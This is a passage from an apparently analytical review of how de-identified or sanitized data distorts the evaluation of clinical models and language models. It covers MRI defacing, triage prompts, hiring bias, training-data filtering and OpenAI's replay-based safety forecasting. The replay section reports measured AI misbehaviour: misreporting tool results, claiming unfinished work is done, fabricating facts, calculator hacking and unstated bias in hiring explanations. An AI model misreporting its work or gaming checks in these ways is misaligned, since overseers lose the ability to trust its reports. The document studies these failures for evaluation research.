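The first two rows differ in time but not in how the hospital extracted the data. The last two differ in extraction but cover the same patients. The total fall in AUROC therefore splits into two parts:

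0.778 − 0.767 = (0.778 − 0.783) + (0.783 − 0.767) = −0.005 + 0.016 = 0.011

The model ranked patients slightly better after the year had passed, but worse on the live feed. By contrast, the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome (1 for infection, 0 for none), worsened by 0.023 over the year and by only 0.003 because of the feed. But predicting the true infection rate of 0.7% for every patient would have scored about 0.007. The model's risk scores are evidently far too high to read as probabilities, so its ranking of patients matters more.

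The fall in AUROC could also be due to chance. Its 95% confidence interval runs from −0.033 to 0.056, and only 188 patients in the live year had the infection. The change in alerts looks more serious. The share of patients flagged as high risk who developed the infection fell from 3.6% to 2.6%. Ötles and colleagues don't estimate how much of this fall came from time and how much from extraction.

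The team found causes by comparing the two versions of each patient's record. About 20% of the features differed on more than 1% of patient-days. The two systems coded ward locations differently, which the hospital could fix by using the same program for both. Other differences arose because staff keep editing records. Doctors cancel or change drug orders, and the flag for an abnormal laboratory result can arrive a day after the result. An archive contains the corrected version, which isn't available to a live model in time. So the team used records of drugs actually given, which arrive later than orders but change less.

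They also replaced one group of live features at a time with the archive's version. For the first half of the live year, correcting patients' medication histories raised AUROC from 0.769 to 0.787, more than any other replacement. The live feed failed on 10 of 356 days. Of the 46 patients whose live and archive risk scores differed by more than 0.5, 41 had long periods affected by these failures.

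None of these causes involves de-identification. A team that develops a model on de-identified records can separate all three effects by adding one more score. Let D be the model's score on de-identified test records, A its score on the same records before de-identification, A′ its score on archive records from the live period, and L its score on the live feed. Then:

D − L = (D − A) + (A − A′) + (A′ − L)

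The three terms measure the effects of de-identification, time and extraction. Only someone with access to the original records can calculate them. In the Boston example, D − A could be zero even if A − A′ was large, and outside developers cannot measure A − A′ because the dates are shifted. No published study appears to report all three terms for one model.

Three live tests published in 2026 also found lower scores than earlier tests, but they don't separate the causes as clearly. In *From prediction to practice*, a model that predicts missed MRI appointments had an AUROC of 0.65 in validation and 0.61 over 13 months of live use. The paper attributes part of the fall to changes in the appointments. The model's most useful clue was that an appointment had no stated reason, and the share of such appointments fell from about 14% in the early training years to 5 or 6%.

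*Prospective validation and real-time implementation* reports an AUROC of 0.874 for a live model that predicts death after surgery, compared with 0.925 for an earlier version. The live model used 32 features and the earlier one 58, so the drop can't be attributed to live data alone. *An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events* describes AI agents that search clinical notes for side effects of cancer immunotherapy. In three months of live use in 2025, the agents scored lower than on older notes, which the paper attributes to changes in how staff wrote notes and in the mix of cases. These results support the claim that live performance is often worse than archived tests suggest, but they don't show that de-identification is the cause.

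### Models that never see an age above 90

Under the Safe Harbor rule, everyone over 89 can appear only as "90 or older". A model trained on these records learns a single average for the whole group. Suppose 20% of patients aged 90 to 94 die after an operation, compared with 35% of those aged 95 or older, and 80% of the group are in the younger band. The model learns a risk of 0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 35%, or 23%. This matches the death rate for the group in de-identified test records. In use, the model overstates the risk for a 91-year-old by 3 percentage points and understates it for a 97-year-old by 12.

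Other models may behave differently when they receive a true age of 97. A decision tree treats 97 like 90, because it couldn't learn to separate them from its training data. A model that multiplies age by a fixed weight continues the trend from younger patients, which may be too steep or too shallow. Testing on de-identified records can't reveal either error.

If merged collections use different codes for the oldest age group, such as 90 at one hospital and 999 at another, a model may treat the code as a sign of the hospital. The *Report of the Medical Image De-Identification (MIDI) Task Group* (2023) therefore advises using the same value throughout a combined collection.

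There is little direct evidence on how much age grouping harms models. *Clinically Interpretable Biological Age Estimation Using CatBoost and SHAP* (2026) uses a US health survey that records everyone aged 80 or older as 80. The team repeated its analysis without this group and found "minor impacts", but published no figures. Leaving this group out can show whether it distorts the model for everyone else, but not how well the model works for people aged 80 or older.

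Other studies measure coarser changes. *Exploring the tradeoff between data privacy and utility* built the same kind of prediction model on an original clinical dataset and on 19 de-identified versions. AUROC ranged from 0.695 to 0.787, and only the two versions that kept just seven of the 13 predictors were significantly worse than the original. De-identification also deleted some patients' records, so the versions don't all cover the same people, and the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of changing ages. The width of age bands can depend on the method. In *The Costs of Anonymization*, a general-purpose program grouped ages into 20-year bands, while one configured for the planned analysis used bands of at most ten years.

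Researchers sometimes work out the hidden ages. *Interpretable machine learning for high-dimensional trajectories of aging health* (2021) uses an English survey that interviews people every two years and hides ages above 90. If someone's ages appear as 87, 89, hidden and hidden, the team fills in 91 and 93. This helps the model but also shows that the protection is weak. Moffatt and Leshin (2024), in *Best Practices in Evolving Privacy Frameworks for Patient Age Data*, warn that anyone who links a patient's old and new records can make the same calculation.

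Moffatt and Leshin, who work for the health data company Datavant, also argue for a higher age limit. The number of Americans aged 90 or older rose from 1.02 million in 1990 to 1.87 million in 2010. In 2010, a limit of 92 would have left at least as many people in the top group as a limit of 90 did in 1990. For women alone, the limit could have been 95. US data holders can already use a higher limit if they choose expert review over Safe Harbor. The paper uses population counts and doesn't test models, so it can't show how much a higher limit would improve predictions.

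### Removing faces from scans

A detailed head scan includes the surface of the face, which software can reconstruct and match to a photograph. The *Summary of the National Cancer Institute 2023 Virtual Workshop* reports that recognition succeeded for 97 to 98% of MRI scans, but for 8% after a program called mri_reface replaced each face with an average one. Older programs delete or blur the face instead.

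Early tests showed that removing the face from a scan could affect measurements of the brain, even though it should not. In *Facing privacy in neuroimaging*, de Sitter, Visser and colleagues (2019) applied three face-removal programs to the scans of 264 people. They then used standard software to measure brain volume in a study of Alzheimer's disease, damaged areas in patients with multiple sclerosis, and tumours in patients with glioblastoma, an aggressive brain cancer.

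The measuring software failed on at most 2% of the original scans and up to 19% of the altered ones. The 19% was for software measuring multiple sclerosis damage after a program called Defacing had removed the faces. The tumour software failed on 17% of scans altered by another program, QuickShear. The brain volume software never failed. A failure meant an error message or no output, so these figures exclude wrong measurements.

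Some of the measurement errors were large. In one patient, the software measured a tumour as 70 millilitres on the original scan and 23 millilitres after QuickShear. Across glioblastoma patients, QuickShear lowered the measured volume by a median of 2.5 millilitres. De Sitter and colleagues compared volumes only for patients whose scans every program processed successfully, which may have left out some of the worst cases.

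The face-removal programs had left the brain tissue intact. De Sitter and colleagues suspect that the errors arose while the measuring software was aligning each head with a standard template, which is harder when part of the head is missing. The errors would then be caused by de-identification itself, since the patient, scanner and date were the same in both versions.

Later studies report better results for newer face-removal programs. *Implementation and Validation of Face De‐Identification (de‐facing) in ADNI‐4* tested four on 183 scans for a large Alzheimer's study. Their effects on brain measurements were small enough for the study to adopt face removal, and it chose mri_reface mainly because that program never altered the brain in the images. *A generalisable head MRI defacing pipeline* (2025) reports two unsatisfactory results in 2,566 scans of patients with meningioma, a tumour of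 the brain's lining. Software outlined almost the same brain area before and after face removal. But outlining a whole brain is easier than measuring a tumour, so this result doesn't rule out the errors that de Sitter and colleagues found.

Wang, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing privacy and performance*, found that the choice of program still matters. They compared mri_reface with QuickShear and PyDeface, both of which delete the face, on 600 MRI and CT scans. One test measured how well software outlined the brain's fluid-filled spaces, using the Dice score, which is 1 when two outlines match exactly and 0 when they don't overlap. The score was 0.98 on original scans, 0.95 after mri_reface, 0.91 after PyDeface and 0.90 after QuickShear.

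Their other tests suggest that a large clinical change can produce only a small change in an automatic score. A model wrote reports on emergency CT scans, and removing the faces lowered a standard measure of overlap with the radiologists' wording only from 0.31 to between 0.29 and 0.30. But three physicians gave reports from the original scans an average of 4.75 out of 6, compared with 2.35 for reports from scans processed with mri_reface and less for the other two programs.

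This result needs confirmation. One physician gave every report from an original scan exactly 5, which is surprisingly uniform. The paper also gives 33,128 scans as the size of both the whole collection and the training set, yet the 200 test scans come from that same collection. The model may therefore have trained on the original versions of its test scans, which would give the originals an advantage in the comparison.

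Most of these studies give altered scans to software designed for intact heads. Models trained on a public collection have the opposite problem, because they learn from altered scans and are then used on intact ones. *Segmentation stability of human head and neck cancer medical images* (Sahlsten, Wahid and colleagues, 2023) tested both directions, using models that outline glands and lymph nodes, which doctors need to locate when planning radiotherapy. Of eight face-removal programs, five failed on every MRI scan, and there were only 29 of 55 patients for whom the other three all worked. The table gives Dice scores for those 29 patients. A model trained and tested on original scans scored 0.760.

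| Face-removal program | Trained and tested on altered scans | Trained on altered, tested on original | Trained on original, tested on altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| mask_face | 0.733 | 0.742 | 0.673 |
| fsl_deface | 0.733 | 0.736 | 0.693 |
| PyDeface | 0.653 | 0.449 | 0.406 |

For mask_face and fsl_deface, the training penalty is only about 0.02, and the matched test slightly understates performance on original scans. Models trained on original scans lost more when they received altered ones, whereas in the early results for clinical text, models trained on sanitized data lost more. Perhaps a model trained on intact heads uses the face as a landmark, while one trained without faces learns to work without it.

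PyDeface produced a training penalty of 0.311, and its matched test overstated performance by 0.204. PyDeface completely deleted one group of neck lymph nodes in about four-fifths of patients, and the model trained on its output never marked those nodes on an original scan. The matched test mostly did not reveal this failure because the nodes were usually absent from the test scans too. Removing faces can also delete a tumour in or near the face.

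Face removal can affect which scans enter a dataset. Provins, Savary and colleagues (2025), in *Removing facial features from structural MRI images biases visual quality assessment*, asked four trained people to rate the quality of 185 brain scans with and without faces. Eye movements leave faint copies of the eyes in the empty space in front of the head, where raters can spot them easily. The same movements blur the image of the brain, but the blur is harder to see. Removing the face also removes the copies, so raters lose the more visible sign that the eyes moved.

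Raters scored scans with the faces removed about 0.05 points higher on average, on a scale from 1 to 4. The difference was larger for poor scans, some of which scored a full point higher. Automatic quality measures barely changed. A hospital can avoid the problem by checking scans before removing the faces, but a developer who receives only the altered scans may have to rely more on automatic checks.

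## How safety behaviour changes between cleaned text and ordinary messages

Many safety tests of language models use short, well-spelled prompts about invented people. Ordinary messages contain typos, strong feelings, irrelevant details and clues about who is writing. Sanitizing accounts for only part of this difference. A test case may also differ from a real message because an expert wrote it, because it requires an answer in a fixed format, or because no user replies to the model. Studies that change one feature and keep the rest of the message the same can show whether that feature affects behaviour.

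### Typing errors, tone and gender in medical questions

Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025), in *The Medium is the Message*, edited about 200 patient messages in nine ways that should not affect medical advice. Some were posts from a medical forum on Reddit, and the others were questions attached to cancer cases that GPT-4 had written. The team left out conditions that depend on the patient's sex. Five of the edits, such as adding typing errors or extra spaces, followed simple rules. Llama-3-8B, a small language model, made the other four by swapping the patient's gender, removing it, making the tone more hesitant, or making the language more dramatic.

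Four models, including GPT-4, answered every version three times. Llama-3-8B then recorded whether each answer told the patient to manage at home, see a clinician, or have a test or other resource. The comparison is paired, and the team subtracted the changes that appeared when it reran the unedited messages. The table gives the remaining percentage-point changes in advice about managing at home.

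| Edit | Advice changed | Wrongly switched to managing at home |
|---|---|---|
| Dramatic language | 12.9 | 5.9 |
| Hesitant language | 9.8 | 2.3 |
| Gender swapped | 7.8 | 5.1 |
| Gender removed | 7.4 | 3.3 |
| Typing errors | 7.0 | 1.8 |
| Exclamation marks | 6.8 | 3.1 |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 3.1 |
| All lower case | 6.0 | 4.6 |
| All upper case | 5.4 | 2.9 |

Overall accuracy did not change, so a test that reported only accuracy would have missed the rise in wrong advice to stay at home.

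Removing gender is the only one of these edits that sanitizes the text. It changed the advice about as often as typing errors did, even though the team chose conditions for which gender should not matter. The other edits show what a developer can miss by correcting the spelling and calming the tone of test messages.

The simple edits give clearer evidence because adding a space cannot add or remove a symptom, whereas a language model that rewrites a worried message may also change how ill the patient sounds. Llama-3-8B could also have misread some answers, although the team checked samples of its output by hand.

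In a second experiment, the same four models diagnosed 1,333 cases, most of them from medical exam questions. Accuracy fell by between 5.2 and 9.1 points for every edit and every way of presenting the case. The average loss was 7.5 points when a model read the whole case at once and 7.6 points when it questioned an AI agent playing the patient, which doesn't support Gourabathina and colleagues' conclusion that conversation makes the problem worse. The losses are also oddly similar across edits. Capital letters lowered accuracy about as much as a swapped gender, so something common to all the edited runs may have contributed.

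### Testing whether doctors change their advice too

A model should change its advice if an edit accidentally makes a case more urgent. To check for this, Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) showed the edited cases in *Sense and Sensitivity* to ten physicians as well as five newer models. Three physicians judged each version, and no physician saw two versions of the same case. The study used the physicians' majority decision on the original version as the correct answer.

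On the original cases, GPT-4o was right 91.7% of the time and the physicians 90.5%. Dramatic language lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by 10.1 points. The team then kept only the cases where the physicians' majority recommendation was the same before and after the edit. The table shows the average change in accuracy on these cases, in percentage points, across four edits of gender and tone.

| Who decided | Manage at home | See a clinician | Test or referral |
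|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | +0.5 | +0.5 | +1.4 |
| GPT-4o | −2.2 | −6.0 | −2.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | −0.7 | −12.5 | −19.5 |
| MedGemma-27B | −3.7 | −0.2 | +0.1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −4.6 | −2.5 | −3.4 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | −6.9 | −16.3 | −15.6 |

The physicians look steady partly because the team selected cases on which they were steady. The models' losses in accuracy are more informative and suggest that changes in medical meaning cannot explain the whole effect, though two versions of a case may still differ in ways that a yes-or-no decision doesn't reveal. MedGemma hardly changed its advice on visits and tests, so large shifts are not inevitable, but it was the least accurate model on the original cases.

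The two experiments focus on opposite errors. *The Medium is the Message* is mainly about models advising too little care after an edit. In *Sense and Sensitivity*, models recommended unnecessary care more often than physicians did, and edits often increased this tendency. The experiments used different models and methods, and they also counted changes in advice differently. The earlier measures of reduced care ignore changes towards more care, so they cannot show which way the advice moved overall. Developers need both counts because advising too little care delays treatment, while advising too much sends people to clinics unnecessarily.

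The later experiment did not include typing errors or extra spaces, so it doesn't show whether newer models still react to them. All five models it tested are also well behind current ones.

### When the answer format looks like unsafe advice

A study published in *Nature Medicine* in 2026 reported that ChatGPT Health gave insufficiently urgent advice in 51.6% of emergencies. The study's prompts described each patient in precise clinical terms, required one of four letters as an answer, and told the model not to ask questions. Such exam-like prompts may also signal to the model that it is being tested, a problem covered in the next section.

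Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, tested six models from early 2026, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on the 60 published cases. They had a language model rewrite each case as a patient might tell it, with instructions to keep every fact. A physician compared the rewrites with the originals and rejected eight (13%), mostly because the urgency or content had changed. Any experiment that relies on a language model to change only the style of a message risks similar errors.

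After replacing the eight rewrites, the team tested both wordings with both kinds of answer. The table gives the share of answers within the range the original study accepted, and the share of emergency answers rated not urgent enough.

| Wording and answer | Accepted answers | Emergencies rated too low |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording, letter | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original wording, free text | 80.6% | 35.4% |
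| Patient's wording, letter | 84.4% | 20.8% |
| Patient's wording, free text | 78.7% | 50.0% |

The patient's wording raised accuracy by 2.6 points when the model had to choose a letter but lowered it by 1.9 points when the model answered freely. A test that changed both the wording and the answer format at once would have shown a fall of 3.1 points, which a reader might have attributed to the informal language.

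The emergency figures come from only four cases, two of asthma and two of diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. Every answer judged not urgent enough was rated "within 24 to 48 hours", one level below "emergency department now". These answers usually told the patient to be seen the same day, and to go to the emergency department if a blood test was high or symptoms returned. The four-level scale has no level for such advice, so the two language models that rated the answers often chose the lower level.

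Of the 720 free-text answers to the patients' messages, 60% depended on something the patient still had to check or report, and 37% asked a direct question. Part of the apparent danger therefore comes from scoring the first reply in a conversation as if it were the final advice. The models also wrote a new answer for each format, so differences in their advice may explain some of it.

Requiring a model to answer with a letter can also create errors. In a separate experiment on one asthma case, Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended emergency care in all 25 free-text answers but never chose the corresponding letter in 25 multiple-choice attempts. Both Claude models were right every time in both formats. Developers should therefore test a model in the format its users will see.

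Removing information from a test case can make its old answer key wrong, because the best advice may change without that evidence. Half of the 60 cases include measurements such as pulse or laboratory results, and the other half omit them. Under the original prompts, accuracy was 86.7% with measurements and 76.9% without them. In the asthma case without measurements, most models did not choose the emergency department, and the physician who audited the answers did not think they had to. Redacting a test result can create the same problem, so a clinician should relabel the redacted case before anyone counts the model's answer as wrong.

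### Real people instead of complete cases

Conditional advice helps only if the patient understands it and supplies the missing facts. Bean and colleagues tested this in a randomized trial with 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom. Their paper first appeared in 2025 as *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, then in *Nature Medicine* in 2026 as *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. Participants read medical scenarios, named conditions that might explain the symptoms, and decided what kind of care to seek. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while a control group used any source they chose.

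When the models received the scenarios directly, they named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right kind of care in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right kind of care in fewer than 44.2%, no better than the control group. Participants often left important details out of their messages, and the models often mentioned a relevant condition that the participant then omitted from the final answer.

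Both tests used the same scenarios, but their messages were not matched one to one because participants wrote their own. Nobody had removed anything from the text, so sanitizing cannot explain the gap of at least 60 points in naming medical conditions. The gap came from having a person relay the case to the model. Bean and colleagues also replaced the participants with users simulated by a language model. The simulated users did better than real people, and their results did not reliably predict where people would fail.

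The participants were acting out a scenario, and people who are actually ill may describe their symptoms better or worse than they did. The models are also old, and a newer one that asks better questions might narrow the gap. Still, developers who only add typing errors to make test messages more realistic will miss failures that arise because users omit facts or misunderstand the reply.

### Why deleting names can hide unequal treatment

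To test for unequal treatment, researchers often give a model two copies of the same document with different names. Suppose a model recommends an interview for 30% of applicants when their names suggest one group and 24% when the names suggest another. If testers replace every name with PERSON-1, the two copies become identical. The model might then recommend 27% of both, so the test would show no gap however strongly the model reacts to names. The overall interview rate wouldn't reveal the problem either, because 30% and 24% also average to 27% if the groups are the same size. The 6-point gap would reappear once the model saw real names again.

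A test without names is appropriate if the deployed system also removes them, but other details can still suggest who someone is. Gourabathina and colleagues removed the signs of gender from their medical messages and asked each model to guess the patient's gender. Further edits, such as extra spaces, still changed the models' advice differently for patients they guessed to be women than for those they guessed to be men. A gap can therefore remain after sanitizing, but the guessed gender may not be its cause, because the two groups contain different patients with different complaints.

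Testers can look for gaps between groups only if they know which group each person belongs to. Sanitizing often deletes that information along with the names. If testers keep a secure copy of the group labels that the model never sees, they can compare results across groups even when the deployed system hides every name.

### Hiring bias that appears with realistic details

Putting names back may not be enough. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) gave models real résumés from IT workers and changed only the names, to suggest a Black or White man or woman. They told the models in several ways not to discriminate. With a simple hiring prompt, the gap between Black and White candidates was under 2 percentage points for all four open models.

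When Meta's name, a location and a description of the company's culture from its careers page were added, the gap for Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 to 11 points in favour of Black candidates. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points when they answered only yes or no. These gaps disappeared when the models were asked to explain their reasoning before answering, but an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates brought them back.

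Each gap comes from paired résumés, and the effect of the added details is the gap with them minus the gap without them. For Mistral, that is 11 − 2, or 9 points. Both conditions included names, so sanitizing the résumés cannot explain the change. The bias did not appear in the simple test because the instructions lacked details that a real employer would include. Across the experiments, the bias consistently favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men. Removing the diversity phrases from Meta's description had little effect.

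Karvonen and Marks also tested résumés without identifying names. They added membership of an alumni group from either a historically Black college, such as Morehouse, or a mostly White university of similar standing, such as Emory. The models favoured candidates from the Black colleges. Further evidence points to race as the reason, although a college can also suggest prestige and region. The team used separate invented cases to find a pattern in the models' internal activity that distinguished Black from White people. Neutralizing this pattern and a similar one for gender greatly reduced the college effect. A prompt filter that replaces names but not colleges could therefore leave much of the bias in place.

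The models' explanations did not reveal the problem. Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when the name suggested a different race or gender, but none of its explanations mentioned race or gender.

In a simpler test, reported in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave 14 models 24,024 pairs of invented candidates for real job postings. GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, accepted only the White-named candidate in 953 pairs and only the Black-named candidate in 443, a gap of 2.12 percentage points across all pairs. Every later model either showed no significant gap or favoured Black names, by at most 3.01 points. GPT-5.4-mini showed no significant gap for race or gender.

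This is good news about how these models respond to names in a short prompt, but it doesn't contradict the earlier result. The postings named the employer, job and location but did not include a culture description or an instruction to accept only the best candidates. Adding these exposed bias in models that had seemed fair, so GPT-5.4-mini still needs testing with them. A model that shows no racial bias may also still show gender bias. Claude 3 Haiku had no significant race gap but accepted women 5.8 points more often than men.

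### Removing dangerous knowledge from training text

Some developers remove text about weapons, abuse or other harmful subjects from a model's training data, but users may still paste such text into prompts. The four pairings of training and test text can also measure the effect of this mismatch.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Their stronger filter removed 8% to 10% of the documents at each stage of training, taking out those containing at least two terms from a list linked to biological threats. They tested the models on biology questions that serve as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge.

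Many published questions of this kind are easy to guess. Choosing the longest answer gets 46% right, compared with 25% for random guessing. The team therefore excluded questions that other models could answer from the options alone. It also ran a stricter test in which a model judged each answer without seeing the others. The filtered models did no better than chance on that test, and their scores on unrelated subjects did not fall. They were also resistant to relearning the knowledge during up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of relevant text.

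The filtered models scored low on questions about biology papers unless the prompt included the relevant abstract. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from abstracts and asked each one with and without its abstract. With the abstract, the filtered and unfiltered models both did well, so filtering had removed stored facts but not the ability to use facts in the prompt. Because the filtered and unfiltered models differ mainly in their training text, the low scores without the abstract can be attributed to filtering.

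A developer who tests only what a filtered model can recall would therefore overestimate its safety once it can search the web. O'Brien and colleagues argue that the added danger may be small, because anyone with the same search tool could read the page directly. This argument is weaker if the page is hard to understand and the model can explain it. Adding circuit breaking, which disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful text, made the models worse at using the abstracts. All the defences failed when the team combined further training with an abstract in the prompt.

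The team also tried replacing facts with false ones, much as surrogates replace real names. A language model rewrote thousands of biology documents to include errors, and the team added the altered documents to the training text. This worked no better than deletion and often raised scores on the biology questions, possibly because the false documents made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better. Invented replacements are therefore not necessarily safer than deletion.

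### Removing toxic text from training data

Filtering abusive language had a different effect. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained versions of Olmo-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, on filtered web text mixed with posts from 4chan, a forum known for abusive content. The posts made up between 0% and 25% of each version's training text. They then gave each model 3,000 prompts each from ToxiGen and Real Toxicity Prompts, two collections that include text likely to provoke abusive replies.

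The table compares the model trained only on clean text with the one whose training text was 10% 4chan posts. Scores run from 0 (least toxic) to 100 (most toxic). Steering adjusts a model's internal activity while it generates text. Preference training teaches a model to favour better answers over worse ones.

| Treatment after training | ToxiGen, clean | ToxiGen, 10% toxic | Real Toxicity Prompts, clean | Real Toxicity Prompts, 10% toxic |
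|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 |
| Instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 24.8 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 |
| Training on example answers | 39.3 | 37.6 | 28.0 | 25.8 |
| Preference training | 38.9 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 13.0 |

Filtering the training text made the output less toxic when the models had no further treatment. After every treatment in the table, the models trained on filtered text were more toxic, so a developer who tested only the untreated models would have chosen the wrong training text. Li and colleagues suggest that training on abusive text helps a model form a clearer internal representation of abuse, which later treatment can suppress. In support of this, simple classifiers detected toxic text more accurately from the internal activity of a model trained with 4chan posts than from that of a model trained without them.

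All the models received the same prompts, but their training sets differed in more than toxicity. The team kept the amount of clean text fixed, so adding 4chan posts also increased the total, and the posts contain slang and arguments as well as abuse. The team picked the 10% version because it did best under steering on ToxiGen, so its advantage there looks somewhat larger than it would on a new test. The gain from training on example answers was small. Preference training gives stronger evidence because its scores improved substantially on both collections.

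Training on toxic text did not by itself protect the model against deliberate attacks. Adversarial prompts succeeded 80% of the time against the model trained on clean text and 82% against the model trained with toxic text. With strong steering, the rates fell to 46% and 38.5% respectively. The gap between the steered models is 15 successes on 200 prompts, which could easily be chance.

Filtering may also make a model worse at recognizing abuse, which matters if a developer wants to use it as a moderator. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) tested this with a large public text collection. A filter that removed about 9% of the data lowered one measure of toxic output on non-toxic prompts from 44.4 to 39.9. Recognition of toxic text on one test fell from 90.7 to 89.9. A moderate filter can therefore reduce toxic output with little loss of recognition, though that loss may matter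 more if the missed messages include threats.

### Choosing what to filter

Filtering training data is most justified when harm requires precise facts that appear in relatively few documents, because a model cannot easily reconstruct a laboratory method that was not in its training data. The effects of filtering also last longer than those of methods applied after training, which matters most for models that anyone can download and modify. The case against filtering is strongest for behaviour that needs no special knowledge. A model can insult someone using ordinary words, and it may need examples of abuse to recognize and avoid it.

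O'Brien and colleagues propose this distinction between knowledge and general tendencies to reconcile their results with those of Li and colleagues. They also tested models that another group had trained on text filtered for harmful content. These models did not consistently resist further harmful training better than unfiltered ones. The explanation is plausible, but none of these experiments filtered both kinds of text from the same model's training data. The biology models had not been trained to follow instructions, and their tests measured knowledge, not willingness to help. The toxicity models had only a billion parameters. Either result could change in a large assistant that has learned to refuse requests.

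For now, it makes sense to filter out rare dangerous facts but to be more cautious about removing every example of abusive language. A developer can check this choice by training small models with and without the filter, giving both the same safety training afterward, and testing them on prompts that contain the kind of text the filter removed. For dangerous facts, the test should include a document that supplies the answer. For abuse, it should include hostile messages and harmless ones that quote an insult, because a model that has seen few examples of abuse may either join in the abuse or refuse to help the person who was insulted.

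## Forecasting deployed behaviour by replaying real conversations

Changing one feature of a message at a time can show whether that feature matters, but a developer has to think of the feature first. A developer can instead take conversations that people have had with an older model and have a new model answer them before its release. The test messages then contain the half-explained problems and odd requests of actual users, except for whatever de-identification has removed. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes this method, which OpenAI calls deployment simulation, and compares its forecasts with the new models' behaviour after release.

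### How a replay works

1. Pick user messages at random from recent, de-identified conversations with the deployed model. Keep each conversation up to and including the chosen message, and delete everything after it.
2. Have the new model write the next answer, under conditions as close as possible to those of the live product.
3. Search the answers for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody is tracking yet, and add them to the list.
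4. Fix the grading instructions for everything on the list and have a grading model mark each answer. The share of answers that show a misbehaviour is the forecast of its rate after release.
5. After release, grade a sample of the new model's live answers with the same instructions and compare the rates.

Suppose a user asked the older model to check a formula, complained about the answer, and then asked for a tax rule. If the third message is randomly chosen, the new model receives the older model's first two answers as if they were its own and writes only the third. The replay ends before the user can react. In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues found that simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve the forecasts.

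The team used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 200,000 came from each of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and 700,000 from GPT-5.4. All were with the "Thinking" versions, which reason before they answer. For GPT-5.4, the team forecast 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven concern disallowed or harmful content, such as hate or help with violence. The other nine include misreporting what a tool returned and claiming that unfinished work is done.

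The sample contains only ChatGPT conversations from users who allow OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. It excludes Temporary Chats, employees' conversations, ChatGPT Enterprise, the programming interface that other companies build on, and the coding agent Codex. It also excludes every conversation with an attached file, so the forecasts don't cover cases such as a user uploading a hospital letter and asking what it means.

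### Forecasts and outcomes

OpenAI's usual test for disallowed content uses prompts that made earlier models misbehave, and covers nine of the 20 categories. Over three releases, the rates for these nine categories changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. Replay correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them, and the usual test in 7. Three of the usual test's six misses were for extremism, where no model failed the test, so it could not predict a change. Replay's one miss was sexual content in GPT-5.2, which rose from 53 to 89 per 100,000 answers although replay had predicted a fall.

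The two methods made predictions about the same 13 cases, so they can be compared case by case. Only replay was right in five cases, and only the hard prompts were right in none. If the methods were equally good, a split this lopsided would occur about 6% of the time. The evidence is a little weaker than that figure suggests because the same categories recur from release to release. For the 14 smaller changes, replay was right 8 times and the hard prompts 9 times, little better than the 7 expected from guessing.

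The next table gives some of the GPT-5.4 forecasts, with rates per 100,000 answers.

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misreporting tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
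| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Replaying conversations predicted the threefold rise in misreported tool results almost exactly. Williams and colleagues measure error by dividing the larger of the forecast and observed rates by the smaller. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of 1.5-fold across the releases, so a typical forecast for a behaviour with a true rate of 10 per 100,000 would be about 7 or 15 per 100,000.

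Forecasting that nothing will change takes much less work than replay. For GPT-5.4, replay was more accurate than this forecast in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was no better (p = 0.66). Williams and colleagues point out that replay was closer in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by at least 1.5-fold. That subset favours replay, because a forecast of no change is wrong by at least 1.5-fold there by definition. Nobody knows before release which categories will change that much. In the other nine categories, replay was closer in only three.

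Only the first set of forecasts preceded GPT-5.4's release. Williams and colleagues registered it on 6 March 2026. They then improved the simulation, filed new forecasts on 20 April, and first looked at the outcomes the next day. They later found and corrected two errors in the data. They compared the forecasts with rates estimated from the hard prompts and report p-values of 0.13 for the March forecasts, 0.006 for the April ones and 0.047 after the corrections. The March forecasts' advantage could therefore be due to chance.

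Replay is therefore good evidence that a particular behaviour may be about to become much more common, but it does not yet reliably predict the rate of every behaviour. OpenAI has continued to use replay. For the GPT-5.5 system card, the safety report released with the model, OpenAI had GPT-5.5 answer de-identified conversations from GPT-5.4.

### Splitting the forecast error

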